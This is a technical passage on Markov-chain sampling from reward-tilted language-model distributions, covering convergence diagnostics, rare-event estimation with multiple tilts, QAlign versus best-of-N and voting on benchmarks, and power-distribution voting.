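### Recording where the text changes

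A record of changes by position shows whether an opening is frozen. After each accepted move, the program finds the first position where the old and new texts differ. The turnover at position i is the number of accepted moves whose first difference is at position i or earlier. Moves that reproduce the old text exactly don't count.

Even a healthy chain with uniform cuts has a much lower turnover near the start. For 40-token texts in the additive model with σ/β = 0.2, a chain of 128 steps regenerates the first token in 1.2 accepted moves on average, the tenth in 13, the twentieth in 28 and the last in 71. Actual turnover will be lower because the model often writes the same token again. (These figures are worked out here.)

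How often the chains replace the opening also limits how precisely their samples can estimate anything that depends on it. To estimate the share of texts that begin with "The" with a standard error of at most 0.1, the chains need about 25 independent replacements of the first token in total, however many steps they take. If each chain replaces it only once, running more chains or proposing complete rewrites more often usually helps more than collecting thousands of different endings.

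The table lists common symptoms with their most likely causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is still rising at the end | The chain is far from its target | Run longer, or start with a larger β and reduce it in stages |
| Each chain has a steady reward, but the chains disagree | Each chain is stuck among different texts | Propose more complete rewrites, or swap texts between chains with different β |
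| The rewards agree, but the early tokens never change | All accepted moves come from late cuts | Propose more complete rewrites and run more chains |
| Many acceptances, but few different texts | The model keeps writing the same endings | Cut less often near the end |
| One text stays for hundreds of steps | Its score is extreme, or the proposal rarely writes such texts | Cap the score, raise β, or include the base model in the target |
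| Texts are unexpectedly long or short | An error in the length correction or the end token, or a preference in the reward | Repeat the small test with unequal lengths |
| The reward rises while human ratings fall | The reward is flawed | Improve the reward or raise β |

Capping the score, raising β or adding the base model changes the target distribution slightly, so the samples no longer represent the original target. If the reward is flawed, running more steps can make the output worse because it brings the chain closer to a bad target.

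### Estimating averages and rare events

The average of any quantity over the chain's steps, repeats included, estimates its average under the target. The simplest way to get a standard error is to run several chains and divide the standard deviation of their averages by the square root of the number of chains. This avoids treating neighbouring steps as independent. If ten chains have averages with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error is about 0.01.

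Samples from a tilted distribution can also be used to estimate how often something happens without the tilt. The program weights each text by exp(−r/β), which undoes the tilt, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. In the four-text example, 11 makes up half of the samples and has a weight of 1/3 before rescaling, while the others have a weight of 1. The estimate for 11 is (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2) = 1/4, its probability under the base model. If the record contains only accepted proposals, the same calculation gives 7/43, or about 0.16.

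A single strong tilt is often not enough to compare the tilted distribution with the base model. Suppose a score is normally distributed under the base model, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one text in 3.5 million scores above 5. A tilt with β = 0.2 moves the average to 5, so half of the samples score above it. But hardly any of these samples have scores that are typical of the base model, so it is hard to determine the relative scale of the two distributions. Intermediate tilts help by producing samples with scores between the two.

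Dorman and colleagues combined their tilts with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a method from molecular simulation. If Nₖ samples come from the tilt with βₖ, each sample y from any tilt gets the weight

w(y) = 1 / Σₖ [Nₖ · exp(r(y)/βₖ) / Zₖ]

where Zₖ is the average of exp(r/βₖ) under the base model. A negative βₖ favours low scores, and ordinary samples count as a tilt whose exponential and Zₖ are both 1. The probability of an event is the sum of w(y) over all the samples in which it occurs. The Zₖ are unknown at first, but each must equal the sum of w(y) · exp(r(y)/βₖ) over all samples, so the program can adjust them until the equations hold. The base model's probabilities cancel, and the calculation needs only the scores.

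The method requires neighbouring tilts to produce some of the same scores. Dorman and colleagues measured this with an overlap matrix, which estimates how likely a sample from one tilt is to appear under another. They required an overlap of at least 0.03, and neighbouring tilts met this threshold.

They compared the result with ordinary sampling using about the same number of generated tokens. In the tails, the combined estimates had much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimated probabilities, and reached densities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could detect. For the readability index, ordinary samples stayed within the range of the training data, while the combined estimates extended well beyond it. On the four other prompts, the combined estimates reached further into the tails in all but one case, a lower tail for which the tilts may have been poorly chosen.

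The estimates in the far tails are still rough. When Dorman and colleagues compared results from half of the steps with results from all of them, most changes were small, but some tail estimates changed by about as much as their own value. They conclude that those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. The changes were similar to or slightly smaller than half the width of the confidence intervals, so they recommend running longer chains rather than more chains. They also warn against interpreting the intervals too strictly, because the intervals come from resampling whole chains and cannot account for kinds of text that no chain found.

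The score used for the tilt can differ from the quantity of interest. Dorman and colleagues advise against tilting directly on a yes-or-no property, such as whether a reply is unsafe, because no intermediate scores lead the chain towards it. They suggest using a graded score that tends to rise with the property, such as the number of suspicious words. The program can still estimate the probability of the original property from the weighted samples.

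They also used the samples to look for a warning sign that takes little compute to check. The texts with extreme readability scores were often repetitive, so a program could count consecutive repeated tokens during generation instead of waiting for the complete text. This would miss extreme texts that aren't repetitive.

### Choosing one answer with QAlign

Many users want one answer rather than a set of samples. If they want a random draw from the target, they can take the last text of a chain that has mixed. To get the best answer, Faria and Smith's QAlign uses the whole chain. It samples from the reward-tilted distribution and then chooses the text with the highest average similarity to all the texts in the chain.

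For questions with a short final answer, similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise, so the choice is a majority vote that counts repeats. For open-ended replies, Faria and Smith use ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share.

Best-of-N instead draws N independent responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Faria and Smith show that this roughly corresponds to sampling from a reward-tilted distribution whose β falls as N grows. If rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, their formula gives a β of about 0.52σ for N = 32 and 0.32σ for N = 1,024. Increasing N therefore increases the effect of any flaw in the reward model, while a longer QAlign chain gets closer to a fixed target distribution.

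The following table gives accuracy in per cent with 1,024 samples per question. The first four methods use TÜLU3-8B-SFT, a model trained to follow instructions. The weighted vote counts each independent response in proportion to exp(r/β). The last column uses a version of the model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 271,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
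|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

TruthfulQA consists of misleading questions, MMLU-Redux tests general and academic knowledge, and IFEval tests whether replies follow detailed instructions. QAlign beat every other method that used the same model. It also had a higher average than the DPO model, but the DPO model did slightly better on three of the five benchmarks. Most of QAlign's lead comes from TruthfulQA.

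The large gap between QAlign and best-of-N is partly due to differences in how strongly the two methods optimize the reward. By the earlier estimate, tuning β to a 50% acceptance rate puts the average reward about 1.5 standard deviations above the base model's, while the best of 1,024 responses is about three standard deviations above it. Comparing QAlign with the best of about ten responses would better show how much the chain itself contributes.

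On IFEval, the weighted vote scored 49.5% and QAlign scored 75.4%, although with enough samples they should choose equally good replies. A few responses with very high rewards may have dominated the weighted vote, or QAlign's chains may have stayed closer to the base model than the target requires. The second explanation is plausible because the reward seems unreliable on this benchmark, where the plain majority vote, which ignores the reward, scored 72.6%. If that explanation is right, QAlign did well partly because its chains had not converged.

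In a separate test, Faria and Smith trained a reward model for school mathematics and used it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On GSM8K, best-of-N at first had a lower error rate than QAlign, but its error rate rose again as the number of samples grew. The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant details, and QAlign needed a lot of computation just to match a majority vote, which uses no reward.

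All these comparisons count computation rather than waiting time, which favours the chain because its steps must run in sequence. The steps are also correlated, so 1,024 votes from one chain carry less information than 1,024 independent votes from the target. In the earlier example where one token determines the answer, the chain switches between right and wrong answers only three or four times in 1,024 steps. Dividing the steps among several chains makes the vote depend less on a single starting text, as long as each chain runs past its burn-in.

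### Voting with samples from the power distribution

Voting works less well with the power distribution. Sharpening made the vote less accurate in all six settings that Yang and colleagues tested on two of their benchmarks, LiveAoPSBench and PHYSICS. Besides the way the power distribution treats separate paths to the same answer, they identify a problem with using one α for every question. For α slightly above 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the power distribution and the base model is about

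(α − 1)² / 2 · (variance of log p(y) among the model's responses)

If log p(y) has a standard deviation of 2 nats on one question and 10 on another, the same small increase in α changes the second distribution 25 times as much by this measure. A value of α that barely changes the distribution for some questions can concentrate almost all of the probability on a few responses for others.

Their remedy replaces the probability of a response with its rank u, the share of the model's responses to the same question that are no more likely. The weight of a response then rises with

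1 − (1 − min{u/m, 1})²

for a chosen m between 0 and 1. This rises quickly at first and levels off at u = m. With m = 0.8, a response at the 40th percentile already gets 75% of the maximum increase in its log weight, so the most likely responses gain little over merely plausible ones. The method applies these weights to a vote over ordinary samples and needs no Markov chain. Yang and colleagues report that it reverses the losses and beats standard voting with the same number of samples.

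Sampling from the power distribution more accurately may not help much either. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* introduces POWER-RLOO, which fine-tunes a model to sample from the power distribution directly. The gains were modest and depended on the model, and output lengths sometimes degenerated. Best-of-N did as well or better without targeting the power distribution. The paper cites this as evidence that the gains come from selecting good answers. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, best-of-N mostly did worse than the entropy-cut chain, but the rule used to select best-of-N's answers was weak.
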